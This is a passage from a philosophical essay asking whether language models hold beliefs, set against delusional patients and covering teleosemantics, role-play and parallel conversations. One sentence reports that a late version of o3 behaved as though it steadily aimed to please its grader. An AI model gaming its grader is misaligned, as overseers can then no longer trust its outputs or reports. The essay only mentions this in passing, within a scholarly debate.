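Miyazono's account depends on natural selection, which did not shape language models, but training might take its place. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people often track the truth because doing so is useful. Similarly, if training preserved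 a representation because marking truths helped the model predict text, then marking truths could be its function, as filtering blood is a kidney's. Nobody has yet traced the history of a representation well enough to show this.

Grindrod uses a related theory about words, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, to argue that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model produces them by relying on a match between its internal states and those things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this is right, it does not show that the model has a mind, since words can be about the world without the system that produced them believing what they say.

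On Clutton's account, models have beliefs only if they can feel assent. None of these experiments tests for that, and a model's statement that it feels convinced is weak evidence, because developers train models on human descriptions of feelings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have conscious experience or a unified set of beliefs, and recommends using words like "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles. Smolin and Wilder's *z* could be such a role, so both sides might accept Smolin and Wilder's results and disagree mainly about whether to use the word "belief".

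Standards loose enough to count the husband's delusion as a belief will therefore probably count some states of language models as beliefs too, unless they require experience or a biological function. A doxasticist can accept this, but one who finds it absurd should not add a requirement just to exclude models. Clutton, who requires experience, and Miyazono, who requires a biological function, have independent reasons for doing so, because they were proposing accounts of human belief. But each requirement makes it harder to find out whether a particular state is a belief.

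### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

The husband has thousands of ordinary beliefs besides his delusion. He knows that people worry about missing relatives and that the police look for them, so we can say what he ought to do if he believes his wife is missing. A capable model can state the same facts, but we can be less sure that they form one connected picture in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research in which activations seemed to mark truth differently for positive and negative sentences about cities.

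The husband also has a body and lasting needs. His failure to search is puzzling because he would lose so much if his wife were really gone. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can really pay a model for winning a bet, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money. When a model walks into a wall on a grid, it fails to carry out an instruction, but we don't know that it has any need that goes unmet. The late version of o3 is easier to interpret because it behaved as though it had a steady goal of pleasing the grader.

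A model can also play a character. If a user asks it to play a patient with Cotard delusion, it will say that it is dead and explain how it can still talk. LU said similar things, but she was not following a request and could not stop when the interview ended. The model's usual manner as a helpful assistant may also be a role, so its sincerity there is hard to judge too. One way around this is to look for representations that guide the model in every role. Even a model playing a liar, for example, needs to represent the truth in order to avoid it. A representation that guides the model across roles is a better candidate for belief than anything it says in one of them.

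Finally, it is unclear what would have the belief. One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A patient may also change his mind from one day to the next, but those changes happen within a single life. If the same model reaches opposite conclusions about who the werewolf is in two simultaneous conversations, we might credit each conversation with a belief, but there may be no answer to what the model itself believes.
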